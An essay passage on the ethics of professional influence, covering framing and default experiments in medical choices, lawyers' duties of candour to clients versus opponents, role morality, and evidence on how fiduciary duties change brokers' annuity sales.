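A harder case is a doctor who tells the truth, wants only what is best for the patient, and chooses her words so that the patient will pick it. Experiments suggest that this would often work.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Everyone saw results for the same two treatments, but in a form that varied by group. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) gives the wording. In the survival version, of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment,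 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The mortality version restated these figures as deaths, so 10 surgical patients die in the short term and no radiation patients do.

Among those who read the survival version, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero looks like a bigger gain than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. Surgery also became more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the probabilities of being alive at different dates. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect could be smaller for real lung cancer patients, who have more time and more at stake.

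An advance directive records what care a patient wants if she later becomes unable to decide. Scott Halpern, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested how defaults in these forms affect the choices of seriously ill patients. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), they randomly gave 132 patients one of three forms. One had comfort-oriented care already ticked, one had life-extending care ticked, and the standard form had nothing ticked. Patients could change the ticked boxes. According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 77% of patients with the comfort default kept it, while 61% chose comfort on the standard form. Of those with the life-extension default, 57% kept it, so at most 43% chose comfort.

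If the groups were equal, only about 44 patients received each form, so the gap between 77% and 61% could be chance. The gap of at least 34 points between the two defaults is much harder to attribute to chance. Halpern thought the result strongly suggested that many patients "do not hold deep-seated preferences" about care at the end of life, but he added, in Medical Xpress' *'Default' options influence patient choices in advance care directives, study shows* (2013), that it did not settle whether hospitals should use such forms.

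His group then ran a larger trial with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics between 2014 and 2016. The defaults again changed what patients chose, but they did not significantly change how many days patients spent alive and out of hospital. This result eases the fear that a default could shorten patients' lives, but it also weakens the hope that defaults would spare them unwanted treatment.

The evidence elsewhere is patchier. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* studied Chinese patients with advanced cancer and found that 32.6% chose comfort when it was the default, against 16.3% when there was no default. Making life extension the default raised the share choosing it from 37.2% to 66%. But the study used two forms without a default, and 58.1% chose life extension on the other one, so the size of this second effect depends heavily on which form is used for comparison. The paper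 concludes that the patients had no deep preferences, which I find hard to reconcile with the two-thirds who rejected comfort when it was already ticked.

People may also give less weight later to a choice made under a default. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) report in *Defaults increase the probability that patients prefer comfort care* that the odds that someone would override a patient's recorded preferences were 1.3 times as high when the form had a comfort default. Their analysis suggests that reduced confidence was the reason. The finding comes from a conference poster and needs confirmation, but the worry is reasonable, because a relative who knows the box was already ticked has less reason to believe the patient meant it.

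### Is it innocent to choose the frame?

A surgeon has to word the survival figure somehow, as defenders of clinical nudges often point out, but that doesn't excuse choosing the words for their effect, any more than a crowded train excuses a deliberate shove. Neutral wording is also easier to find than their argument assumes. The surgeon can say that 90 in 100 survive and 10 die. One number has to come first, but Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally treat equivalent descriptions alike when they can see that they are equivalent. A hospital can likewise leave the boxes on a form blank, though the defenders do have a point about blank forms if the two Chinese ones really produced such different answers.

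Shlomo Cohen made a better argument, which doesn't depend on inevitability, in a 2013 article on nudging and informed consent. Doctors have long had to choose between respecting a patient's decision and protecting her from it. He suggested that a nudge can sometimes do both, because it guides her towards the better option and leaves her free to refuse. He conceded that some nudges improperly exploit patients' cognitive weaknesses, but defended many others.

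In a 2012 article, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby proposed that bioethicists replace "manipulation" with "nonargumentative influence" as the term for everything between argument and coercion, because the old label seemed to settle the moral question in advance. She asks how an influence affects the person's autonomy and what relationship the two people have. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets work on the emotions, but they may help smokers appreciate a danger they already know about in the abstract. She asks the same questions about a surgeon who quotes survival rates to get consent.

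Critics reply that leaving every option open is not enough. Joseph Raz had already observed that manipulation, unlike coercion, interferes with how a person chooses rather than with her options, and T. M. Wilkinson has argued that nudges can manipulate for this reason. Yashar Saghai requires that the person be able to notice and resist the influence easily. A frightened patient on her third appointment of the day may not be able to, even if a healthy person choosing lunch in a canteen could.

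Whether a nudge that is good for the patient counts as manipulation depends on the definition. On Barnhill's, manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, so a helpful nudge would usually not count. Jason Hanna asks whether a nonrational influence makes the person's deliberation worse, and a frame that calmed an exaggerated fear might make it better. Massimo Renzo thinks you can manipulate people into doing what they have reason to do by getting them to do it for the wrong reason. A patient who chooses the right operation because "90%" sounded nice would be an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others, including Wilkinson and Cass Sunstein, allow that a nudge can be manipulative and still justified.

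A more practical objection follows from the lung cancer figures. A patient who wants to see her daughter's wedding next spring has a reason to prefer radiation, since more patients are alive a year after radiation than a year after surgery. A patient who wants the best chance of seeing his children grow up has a reason to prefer surgery. A surgeon who tells them both that 90% survive the operation nudges them both towards surgery, and does one of them a disservice. She won't know which one unless she asks what they care about. Once she has asked, she can explain which treatment fits their answers. So in cases like this one, a nudge either relies on a guess about the patient's values or is mostly unnecessary.

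This objection is weaker when nearly everyone would want the same thing. Suppose a man with appendicitis refuses surgery because his uncle died under anaesthetic in 1974. The surgeon has explained that anaesthesia is much safer now, but he is still afraid. Telling him how many patients go home well, without dwelling on the few who don't, might save his life, and if that is manipulation, I think stronger reasons could outweigh the objection to it. But she still has to tell him the material risks, and his fear doesn't justify hiding them. Where the law requires disclosure, she can use framing to change little more than the emphasis.

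### Recommending, warning and encouraging

Doctors may still recommend a treatment. In *Montgomery*, the judges said that a doctor should explain why she thinks one treatment is medically preferable, once the patient knows the considerations for and against each. They quoted 2008 guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, under which a doctor may recommend an option but "must not put pressure on the patient to accept their advice". An older opinion that the AMA (2012) reprinted obliged doctors to recommend a treatment and help the patient choose.

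Doctors may also warn patients, and sometimes must. A doctor who shows a smoker the damage on his own lung scan will probably frighten him, but his fear is warranted. It would be wrong for her to tell him he will be dead by Christmas if she has no grounds to think so. Doctors may encourage patients too, even where this works partly by making them feel better about the treatment. The AMA recommends skilful reassurance as an honest way to get something like a placebo effect, and a doctor may tell a patient "you've handled worse than this" if that is true.

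A doctor is harder to defend if he tells a patient that most people in her position sign the consent form this week. If waiting a month is just as safe, waiting is a reasonable alternative, and under *Montgomery* he would probably have to mention it. Once he has, his remark puts little pressure on her to hurry. He could still tell her that he would have the operation soon himself because, in his experience, people find the waiting worse than the surgery. If he believes that, he is giving her a reason, and she can decide whether it applies to her.

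## Why may a lawyer press an opponent but not a client?

Unlike a doctor, who usually has only the patient to persuade, a lawyer spends much of the day trying to influence people on someone else's behalf. We can therefore compare how the rules treat the same speaker with different listeners. Suppose an American lawyer represents a cyclist who was hit by a van. He has told her privately that he would settle for $40,000, but she tells the van driver's insurer that he won't take less than $60,000. Most lawyers would call that ordinary bargaining, and the professional rules allow it. The insurer offers $40,000 and hints that it would go higher after another month of argument. The lawyer is tired of the case, so she tells the cyclist that $40,000 is the insurer's limit. She has lied about a settlement limit both times, but only the lie to her client breaks the rules.

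### What a lawyer owes a client

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US professional body for lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They aren't binding themselves, but most states base their binding rules on them. Rule 1.4, as reprinted by the Practising Law Institute, requires a lawyer to tell her client about settlement offers and explain the case well enough for him to make informed decisions. The client decides whether to settle, but the cyclist's lawyer has in effect decided for him. Rule 2.1 also requires her to use independent judgement and give candid advice.

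The ABA's comments on these rules let a lawyer put unwelcome advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits" and delay telling a client something if he would probably react rashly. For example, she might withhold a psychiatric diagnosis if the examining psychiatrist thinks hearing it would harm the client. This resembles the therapeutic exception for doctors. She may not hold anything back for her own convenience.

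Several other rules cover situations where a client would struggle to tell good advice from self-serving advice. A lawyer may not act if her own interests create a significant risk that she will serve the client less well, unless she reasonably believes she can still do the job properly and the client consents in writing. If an insurer or a relative pays the bill, the client must agree, and the payer may not interfere with the lawyer's judgement.

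The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* restricts business deals with clients because, according to its commentary on Rule 1.8, legal skill combined with a client's trust creates "the possibility of overreaching". If a lawyer drafting a will learns that her client needs money and offers him a loan, the terms must be fair and set out in writing he can understand. She must also advise him in writing to consider seeing another lawyer, give him time to do so, and get his signed consent. But a lawyer whose client is a bank can open an ordinary account there without these steps, because she has no advantage over the bank in that transaction.

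A lawyer may accept a Christmas present from a client, but she may not ask for a substantial gift, or draw up a will or deed that gives her one, unless she and the client are relatives or similarly close. She may accept a large gift if she did not ask for it or draft the document that gives it, though the client might later get it back under the doctrine of undue influence. Washington State Bar News' *'Tis the Season* (2025) links the rule to concern about undue influence, but a lawyer can break it without influencing anyone. In the Maryland case *Attorney Grievance Commission v. Stein*, a lawyer prepared a will in 1998 that left him a substantial gift. His client, Mrs Lindinger, was competent until very near the end of her life, and the hearing judge found no indication of improper influence. The judge still found that he had broken the rule, because no independent lawyer had advised her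 on the gift.

The rule on sex with clients is similar. The American Bar Association bans it even if the client consents and the case doesn't suffer, partly because an emotionally involved client probably can't give adequate informed consent. Relationships that began before the lawyer took the case are exempt. The rule covers only current clients, while the psychologists' rule continues for at least two years after therapy. Not every state has accepted it. In 2019 a committee of the Virginia bar proposed a similar ban, and the Virginia State Bar's *Amendments to Rule 1.8 regarding conflict of interest* (2021) lists the proposal as rejected.

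### What a lawyer may do to everyone else

Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly tell outsiders anything false about the law or the facts if it is *material*, meaning that it matters to the dealings. She must also disclose a material fact if silence would help her client commit a crime or fraud, unless her duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure. California was the last state to adopt a version of the rule, in November 2018, according to Hendlin.

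According to the official comment in Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, though half-truths can count as misrepresentations. Often she has to keep quiet. If the insurer's lawyer overlooks a good defence, the cyclist's lawyer must not mention it, as Spahn (2016) explains. But it would be a failing if she overlooked a good argument for her own client.

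A second comment allows her false claim about the $60,000. It says that under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", people ordinarily do not take certain statements as statements of material fact. These include estimates of price or value, and what a party says it would accept to settle a claim. An ABA ethics committee applied this in Formal Opinion 06-439, which gives lawyers some leeway within limits, according to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says those limits rule out specific, verifiable falsehoods, such as misstating a cost or claiming to have evidence that doesn't exist. State bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance policy limits, and for settling a case without revealing that the client had died, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2000).

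The ABA lets lawyers misstate their limits to opponents on the ground that nobody takes such statements at face value. That can't be the whole truth, because the lawyer would have no reason to mention the $60,000 figure unless the insurer might believe it. A better defence is that a claims handler hears such figures every day, bluffs in return, and can easily protect his employer by making a low offer and waiting.

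This defence fails if the listener has never negotiated before. As *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* points out, the comment does not define the accepted conventions or specify whether both sides have to share them. Hope Todd writes in a D.C. Bar column that the rule "permits a degree of guile", which leaves a lawyer to judge how much. Minnesota has simplified the rule a little by dropping the word "material". Its *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, bars a lawyer from knowingly making any false statement of fact or law.

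Other rules give more protection to people who can't look after themselves. If the van driver has a lawyer in the case, Rule 4.2 bars the cyclist's lawyer from discussing it with him directly without his lawyer's consent (LawShelf, *Negotiator's Duties to Others*). If he has no lawyer, Rule 4.3 forbids her to pretend to be neutral, and she must try to correct him if he seems to think she is. When his interests conflict with her client's, the only legal advice she may give him is to find a lawyer. The main aim, according to ACC Docket, is to stop overzealous lawyers from using their skills to exploit people who may not understand what they are agreeing to.

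Rule 7.3 protects people before they become clients. Lawyers looking for paid work generally may not approach strangers in person or by telephone and offer to represent them. The ABA's comment explains that someone who has just been in an accident may already be overwhelmed and struggle to weigh the alternatives while a trained advocate presses for an immediate answer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld Ohio's punishment of Albert Ohralik, a lawyer who had visited an 18-year-old in hospital after a car crash and got her to sign up with him while she was in traction. The state did not have to prove he had harmed her. Letters and advertisements are mostly allowed, because people can throw them away.

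The strictness therefore doesn't depend only on whether somebody is a client. The ABA's statement of scope, in the American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, says that most of a lawyer's duties to a client begin when the client asks for legal services and the lawyer agrees to provide them. But the accident victim in hospital hasn't agreed to anything, and she still gets more protection against sales pressure than a customer at a car dealership. Like a client, she is in a poor position to judge what the lawyer tells her.

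### Where England and Wales differs

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code, in force since 2019, forbids solicitors to mislead or attempt to mislead "your clients, the court or others", whether by what they do or by what they leave out. It does not require the falsehood to be material, and it does not mention the conventions of negotiation. An English solicitor who invented the $60,000 minimum could still argue that an experienced insurer was not misled, but she would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "mislead". She would be safer telling the insurer that she will advise her client to refuse anything less, if that is true. Barristers have a similar rule against knowingly or recklessly misleading anyone.

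The English code forbids solicitors, in a single sentence, from taking unfair advantage of clients "or others", so its wording separates clients from opponents less sharply than the Model Rules do. The difference between the two groups comes mainly from the code's separate duties to act in the client's best interests and to keep the client's affairs confidential.

England is stricter than the United States about conflicts with the lawyer's own interests. A solicitor must not act if there is such a conflict or a significant risk of one, and the client can't waive the rule, whereas American clients often can. The English code is less specific about sex, with no separate ban on relationships with clients. It relies on the general rules against abusing one's position and acting in a conflict.

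### How lawyers steer clients in practice

The Model Rules have no counterpart to Rule 4.1 for clients. The cyclist is protected against lies by the rule on communication, the duty of candid advice and a general ban on dishonesty. Lisa Lerman's *Lying to Clients* (1990) suggests that these protections were not always enough. Lerman, a law professor, interviewed twenty lawyers in private practice, who described padding bills, hiding mistakes, exaggerating their experience and giving false excuses for delays. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these practices were, but they do show that the lawyers knew the methods well. The accounts are probably true, since people seldom admit to misconduct they didn't commit. Much of the deception Lerman heard about served the lawyers themselves, so it would be wrong on almost any ethical theory.

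Stephen Ellmann's *Lawyers and Clients* (1987) argued that even well-meaning lawyers can manipulate their clients when they use "client-centred" counselling. David Binder and Susan Price had developed this method in the 1970s to stop lawyers from making their clients' decisions. The lawyer listens sympathetically, lays out the alternatives with their likely consequences, and lets the client choose. But a lawyer who has learned to respond warmly may draw out things that the client would rather have kept to himself. She also decides which alternatives to discuss and how to describe them. Ellmann did not think that all of this was wrong, and some of it may help a nervous client to say what he wants.

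William Simon's *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy* (1991) describes a client he calls Mrs Jones, an older Black woman whom the police had accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. The prosecutor offered a deal of probation without a trial. Simon had almost no experience of criminal work and had brought in a more experienced friend. Simon explained the advantages and disadvantages to Mrs Jones as neutrally as he could, mentioning that a deal would mean giving up on justice, and she decided to go to trial. His friend then went over the same options, saying less about justice and putting more emphasis on the small risk of jail, and she took the deal.

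The experiments on lung cancer showed the same thing with hundreds of people, which is stronger evidence than one conversation in which the second lawyer also had more authority. Simon concluded that lawyers often can't avoid influencing a client's decision, and that good lawyers will often have to judge what is best for the client and steer the client towards it. In practice, it then becomes hard to distinguish respecting clients' choices from looking after their interests.

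As with the surgeon, one reply is that the lawyer should ask what the client cares about and then say which option suits it. But Mrs Jones seems to have cared about both justice and safety, and she may have had no settled preference between them until somebody made one of them vivid. That doesn't entitle the lawyer to choose the emphasis without telling her. The lawyer can say, "I would take the deal, because even a small chance of jail frightens me more than it seems to frighten you." Mrs Jones might well follow that advice, but she would know whose judgement she was following. Rule 2.1 already requires this kind of candour, which is much less demanding than perfect neutrality.

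### Can a role permit what would otherwise be wrong?

A lawyer's role gives her extra duties to her client, but it also seems to excuse her for treating other people badly. She may bluff an opposing insurer, keep quiet about its lawyer's mistake and cross-examine a truthful witness to make him look unreliable. *The fiduciary relationship* uses the term *separatism* for the general idea that a professional relationship suspends some of ordinary morality. Anyone who uses roles to explain why professionals face stricter rules has to say whether roles can also loosen the rules.

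Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher, argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that professional roles mostly can't justify acts that would otherwise be wrong. One of his main examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, then beheaded him, and later executed several of the revolutionaries. Applbaum imagines Sanson defending his career with arguments that respectable professionals use: he was only doing his job, somebody else would have done it, and it was not for him to judge the sentence. If those arguments seem weak coming from Sanson, a lawyer needs a better one to justify pressing an opponent.

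A lawyer who intentionally leads a jury to believe something false has misled the jurors, even if she and her profession call it advocacy rather than deception. A practice can sometimes change what an act is. A baseball player who steals second base isn't a thief, because no one has lost any property. But the misled jurors have the same complaint they would have against anyone else who deceived them. Applbaum concludes, in a passage that Russell quotes, that institutions "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be prohibited".

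The client can't give this permission either. The cyclist can authorise his lawyer to do only what he may do himself, so if he would wrong the insurer by lying about his injuries, he can't authorise her to lie about them for him.

Defenders of the adversary system answer that a lawyer can argue for one side because the other lawyer will correct her exaggerations and a judge or jury will decide. The preamble to the Model Rules says that when the other side is well represented, a lawyer can argue zealously for her client "and at the same time assume that justice is being done". Confidentiality also helps, because people who can speak freely are more likely to seek legal advice and learn what the law requires. In criminal cases, defenders also argue that someone facing the power of the state has a right to one person who is wholly on his side, even if trials would find the truth more often without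 such a lawyer.

These arguments depend heavily on the setting. The preamble's assumption fails when the other side has no lawyer or a much worse one. The criminal argument doesn't apply to a company that wants to avoid paying its suppliers. And when the cyclist's lawyer bluffs the insurer on the telephone, no judge is listening. Her bluff has to be defended on the grounds that insurers know the practice, use it themselves and can cope with it. Applbaum could accept that, but then the insurer's acceptance makes the bluff permissible, and the lawyer's role hardly matters, because the cyclist could have made the same bluff himself.

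### Does a role add reasons or remove them?

The dispute is about how a role affects the reasons a person already has. On the balancing view that Applbaum and David Luban share, a role only adds to those reasons. Luban thinks that the two defence lawyers who kept their client's secret about the hidden bodies were justified, because the adversary system is valuable enough in criminal cases to outweigh the families' grief. Russell follows Luban's critics in doubting that it does. The lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, could have sent the police an anonymous tip. This would probably have done little damage to public faith in lawyers, and the parents, some of whom appealed directly to Armani, would have learned what had happened to their children. If so, the balancing view implies that lawyers should depart from their role whenever they can do so discreetly. One parent later said that lawyers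 should think about the victims too, and might not see this implication as an objection.

At the other extreme, Tim Dare holds that ordinary morality can justify a role's rules, but once those rules are legitimate, they alone determine what the person in the role should do. Russell calls this the "shielding" model. It easily explains Armani's silence, but it would equally protect a tobacco lobbyist who misleads the public without quite lying. Even Quinlan, whom Russell treats as sympathetic to shielding, insisted that everyone in every job must be honest and avoid gratuitous harm.

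Simmons denies that a position has moral force of its own in either direction. If a lawyer has a moral duty to her client, it is because she promised to help him, he relies on her, or some other general principle applies. The job description shows what she agreed to do. The duty is no weaker on this view, but a bad institution can't create a moral duty merely by writing it down.

Russell's own filtering model lies between balancing and shielding, and its distinction between compulsory and optional filters fits lawyers especially well. A lawyer advising the cyclist must ignore her own wish to be rid of the case, so that filter is compulsory. Optional filters let her set certain considerations aside without requiring her to, and much of her freedom to press opponents is of this kind. Under an ABA comment, a lawyer need not press for every advantage that might be realised for a client, and nothing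 in Rule 4.1 requires her to bluff. So if she uses a hard bluff on a frightened van driver who has no lawyer, she can't fully answer criticism by saying that the rules allowed it.

Applbaum's objection is weaker against strict duties than against special permissions. A lawyer who takes on a client accepts the burden of candour herself, so nobody else has to agree to it, whereas a permission to mislead burdens the person misled, who usually had no say. But some duties to a client also burden outsiders, as when Armani's silence protected his client, Robert Garrow, and left the parents searching.

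## Do stricter duties change how financial advisers behave?

The lawyers Lisa Lerman interviewed deceived their clients even though they knew they weren't supposed to, so a strict rule may change very little. The effect of stricter duties is hard to measure in law or medicine, because nearly everyone in the profession owes the same ones. Financial advice in the United States is a better test. Two people, sometimes a few miles apart, can sell the same type of retirement product to similar customers under different duties, and economists can compare what they sell.

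### Who owes what

American investment advisers are fiduciaries under federal law. The leading case is *SEC v Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, brought against the publisher of an investment newsletter. On several occasions in 1960, the firm bought a share, recommended it to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its holding at a profit when the price rose, without telling them about its own trades. The Supreme Court held that the SEC could force the firm to disclose such trades without proving that it meant to cheat anyone or that any subscriber had lost money. The justices reasoned that an adviser who trades this way may be drawn "consciously or unconsciously" to shares that will jump when he recommends them.

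The Court read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as an attempt to eliminate advisers' conflicts of interest, "or at least to expose" them. Under 2019 SEC guidance, advisers may generally keep a conflict if they disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. ScholarFP, a blog that campaigns for a fiduciary standard, argues that this misreads the case and that disclosure alone doesn't meet a fiduciary's obligations.

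*Brokers* sell investments, usually for commission. As Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) explain in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, the 1940 Act left brokers out because people thought of them as order takers, but brokers now do much the same work for ordinary savers as investment advisers do. For years brokers only had to treat customers fairly and recommend "suitable" products, and they could choose whichever suitable product paid them most. Since June 2020 the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has forbidden brokers to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's when making recommendations. They have to consider costs and reasonable alternatives, and their firms must end short-term sales contests and quotas for particular securities. But the duty applies when a broker makes a recommendation, and brokers generally don't have to monitor the account afterwards.

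State law can go further. Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors*, points out that anyone who acts as a client's agent is a fiduciary under the common law of agency, whatever title federal law gives them. State courts disagree on whether brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty.

The Department of Labor regulates advice about workplace retirement savings under ERISA, a 1974 statute that is stricter than the SEC's rules. But the statute binds only people who meet the department's five-part test from 1975. They must give investment advice regularly, by mutual understanding, as a primary basis for the saver's decisions, and with the saver's own needs in mind. A broker who persuades a retiring worker to move her life savings out of her employer's plan can fall outside the test because he advised her only once, even though this may be the largest financial decision she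 ever makes.

The department has tried twice to close this gap. A federal appeals court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018. Its 2024 replacement extended fiduciary duties to many transfers out of employers' plans and many annuity recommendations, according to WorldatWork. Two Texas judges suspended that rule before it took effect, and both had set it aside by 17 March 2026, according to Mealey's *With DOL Dropping Opposition, 2024 ERISA Fiduciary Rule Is Vacated* (2026). The 1975 test formally returned on 20 April, and the department has no current plans for a new rule, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026). The department also withdrew a 2020 interpretation under which advice to move retirement savings could count as starting a regular relationship. So a broker who gives such advice only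 once will usually answer to Regulation Best Interest and state law, both of which the Texas ruling left in place, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026).

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has since July 2023 required financial firms to "deliver good outcomes" for retail customers, avoid foreseeable harm and act in good faith. It covers even firms that give no advice, and it doesn't make firms fiduciaries. But it comes closer than the American rules to naming manipulation, because the regulator's guidance lists exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand as an example of bad faith. At the end of 2012, Britain had already banned product companies from paying commission on retail investment advice.

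### A commission and no false statement

Suppose a 45-year-old American engineer changes jobs and asks a broker what to do with her $100,000 of retirement savings. The broker is considering two funds. An index fund, which tracks the stock market, charges 0.2% a year and pays him $250 if she buys it. A fund whose managers pick shares charges 1.2% a year and pays him $4,000. The fund companies pay him out of their fees, so she never gets a bill.

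The adviser tells his client that the managed fund beat the market in six of the last ten years, that an index fund falls as far as the market does, and that he put his own mother into the managed fund. All of this is true, but he doesn't mention that the managed fund did worse than the market over those ten years after fees, or that the index fund costs a sixth as much.

If both funds earn 6% a year before fees, after twenty years she will have about $309,000 in the index fund or $255,000 in the managed one. She loses roughly $53,000 so that he can earn an extra $3,750, and the fund company keeps most of the difference.

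A rule against lying wouldn't prohibit anything in this conversation. The old suitability rule hardly restricted it either, since a fund of shares is a suitable investment for a 45-year-old. An adviser with a duty of loyalty to her could not defend the recommendation on these facts. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker would have to explain why the managed fund was worth six times the price, and he might say that he honestly values a manager who can sell before a crash.

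The adviser might believe that. On accounts of manipulation that require trickery, he manipulates the client if he chooses his facts to mislead her, but probably not if the prospect of $4,000 has made the six good years easier for him to remember. She loses the same amount either way, and nobody else can tell which happened, so Haughey's defence of the no-profit rule applies to commissions too.

### What advisers recommend to mystery clients

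Real advisers do steer clients in this way, as Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) found in *The Market for Financial Advice*. They hired and trained auditors to pose as clients and sent them on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Each auditor brought one of several prepared portfolios. Some portfolios contained a mistake that pays the adviser, such as chasing last year's best performers, which leads to frequent trading. Others gave the adviser little to earn, including a well-diversified set of index funds with very low fees, which a disinterested adviser would mostly have left alone.

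The advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes, and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients who chased returns, and urged even those who already held the good index portfolio to buy actively managed funds with higher fees. In a statement to Congress, Schoar attributed this to advisers' dependence on the fees their customers generate. She said honest advisers may struggle to compete for customers who know little about finance, because other advisers can attract them with exaggerated claims.

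The auditors never invested any money, and advisers do most of their work for a client after the first meeting. The study also didn't compare advisers who owed different duties, so although it found the problem that a fiduciary duty is supposed to solve, it doesn't show whether the duty solves it.

### What happens when the duty gets stricter

The best evidence comes from annuities, which are contracts with an insurance company. In a *deferred* annuity, the saver pays in money that grows for some years and can later provide an income for life. In a *variable* annuity, the growth depends on investment funds that the saver picks. These contracts are complicated, and insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. Egan, Ge and Tang estimated in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022) that sales of variable annuities responded four times as strongly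 to brokers' interests as to investors' interests.

They then looked at what happened after the Department of Labor proposed to make brokers fiduciaries for retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and sales in general became more sensitive to expenses. Insurers also offered relatively more cheap products, and the researchers estimate that investors gained overall. The rule never took full effect, so brokers and insurers must have been preparing for it. But a comparison of before and after can't rule out other causes, and competition that was coming anyway may partly explain why insurers launched cheaper products.

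Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by comparing places rather than dates. A large, unnamed insurer gave them its sales records from 2013 to 2015. They kept the 22,472 contracts from counties on either side of state borders where one state's courts treated brokers as fiduciaries and the other's didn't.

Neighbouring counties can differ in ways unrelated to the law, so the researchers used a second group of sellers as a check. About four-fifths of the sellers in these counties were registered both as brokers and as investment advisers, and federal law made them fiduciaries on both sides of the border. If richer or shrewder customers explained the better sales in the stricter states, this group's sales should have been better there too.

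Annuities sold by the dual-registered group had almost the same returns in both places, while those sold by ordinary brokers had higher returns where the brokers were fiduciaries. After adjusting for risk, this difference was about 0.25 percentage points a year larger for ordinary brokers than for the dual-registered group, on an average return of 2.8%. On a typical broker's contract of $119,000, that comes to about $300 a year. The estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to almost half a percentage point. The improvement held up when the researchers allowed for customers who cash in early and pay a penalty. Fiduciary brokers also sold fewer variable annuities and more of a simpler kind that protects savers from losses.

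Simply comparing brokers with fiduciaries would not have shown this. In the states without a broker duty, the annuities sold by brokers had slightly better risk-adjusted returns than those sold by dual-registered fiduciaries. That difference doesn't show that fiduciary duties make advice worse, because the two groups work for different firms, on different commission terms and with different clients. A person's legal status alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their advice.

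A stricter duty might improve the average quality of advice in two ways. It might make bad advice more expensive to give, because clients can sue over it. Or it might raise every firm's legal and record-keeping costs, which opponents of fiduciary duties stress, and drive out some of the worse firms while the others carry on as before. The researchers' model attributes only 2% of the improvement to firms leaving the market. The best annuities were also better on the strict side of the border, where 3.3% of brokers' contracts beat comparable contracts by at least a percentage point, compared with 1.3% on the lenient side. If higher costs had only driven firms out, the best annuities would have been no better, because the remaining firms would still be selling the same products.

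The evidence within firms is weaker. A comparison of brokers at the same firm on both sides of a border found no difference in risk-adjusted returns, though most other features of the products improved. The lack of a difference may be noise, because the firms that work on both sides are an unusual group.

Most of these customers did not know which duty applied. SEC studies have found that people often can't tell a broker from an adviser, and that many assume everyone is a fiduciary. So the duty seems to work because brokers know that a disappointed customer may complain or sue and find out what they owed her, rather than by making customers trust the right people. In the published version of the study (2025), Bhattacharya and colleagues also simulated stricter duties than any state imposed, and advice kept improving. But that result depends on their model, and the sales all took place before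 Regulation Best Interest, which has probably narrowed the gap between the two sorts of broker.

### Who loses access to advice

The same duty reduced the number of brokerage firms by 16%, or about half a firm in the average border county, which had about three. Most of the decline was among small local firms. The total number of firms, including those with dual registration, fell by about 9%, which could be due to chance.

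Brokers' representatives say that stricter duties hurt customers with little money, because a firm that can be sued over every recommendation will stop serving small accounts. A 2017 Deloitte survey of 21 firms, carried out for the industry's trade association, found that about half had limited or ended commission-based advice on retirement accounts in response to the Labor Department's rule. The firms surveyed opposed the rule, and many customers could move to an account with an annual fee. Still, an annual fee can be bad value for someone who trades once in five years.

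An earlier draft of the border study by Bhattacharya and colleagues found no fall in the amount of money going into annuities. This counts against the idea that strict duties leave many people without advice, but not conclusively, since a few large contracts could offset the loss of many small ones. None of these studies followed the people who went without advice. The engineer would have done better without a broker if she had bought the index fund herself, but someone who would otherwise leave $100,000 in a current account for twenty years might be better off even in the managed fund.

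### Can disclosure replace loyalty?

A milder remedy would let the broker keep his $4,000 but require him to tell the engineer about it. She could then discount his advice, as she would a car dealer's. This assumes that she knows how much to discount it and that disclosure won't change the advice he gives.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from other students who had a much better look. The estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more the higher the estimate was, and in one group the estimators knew this.

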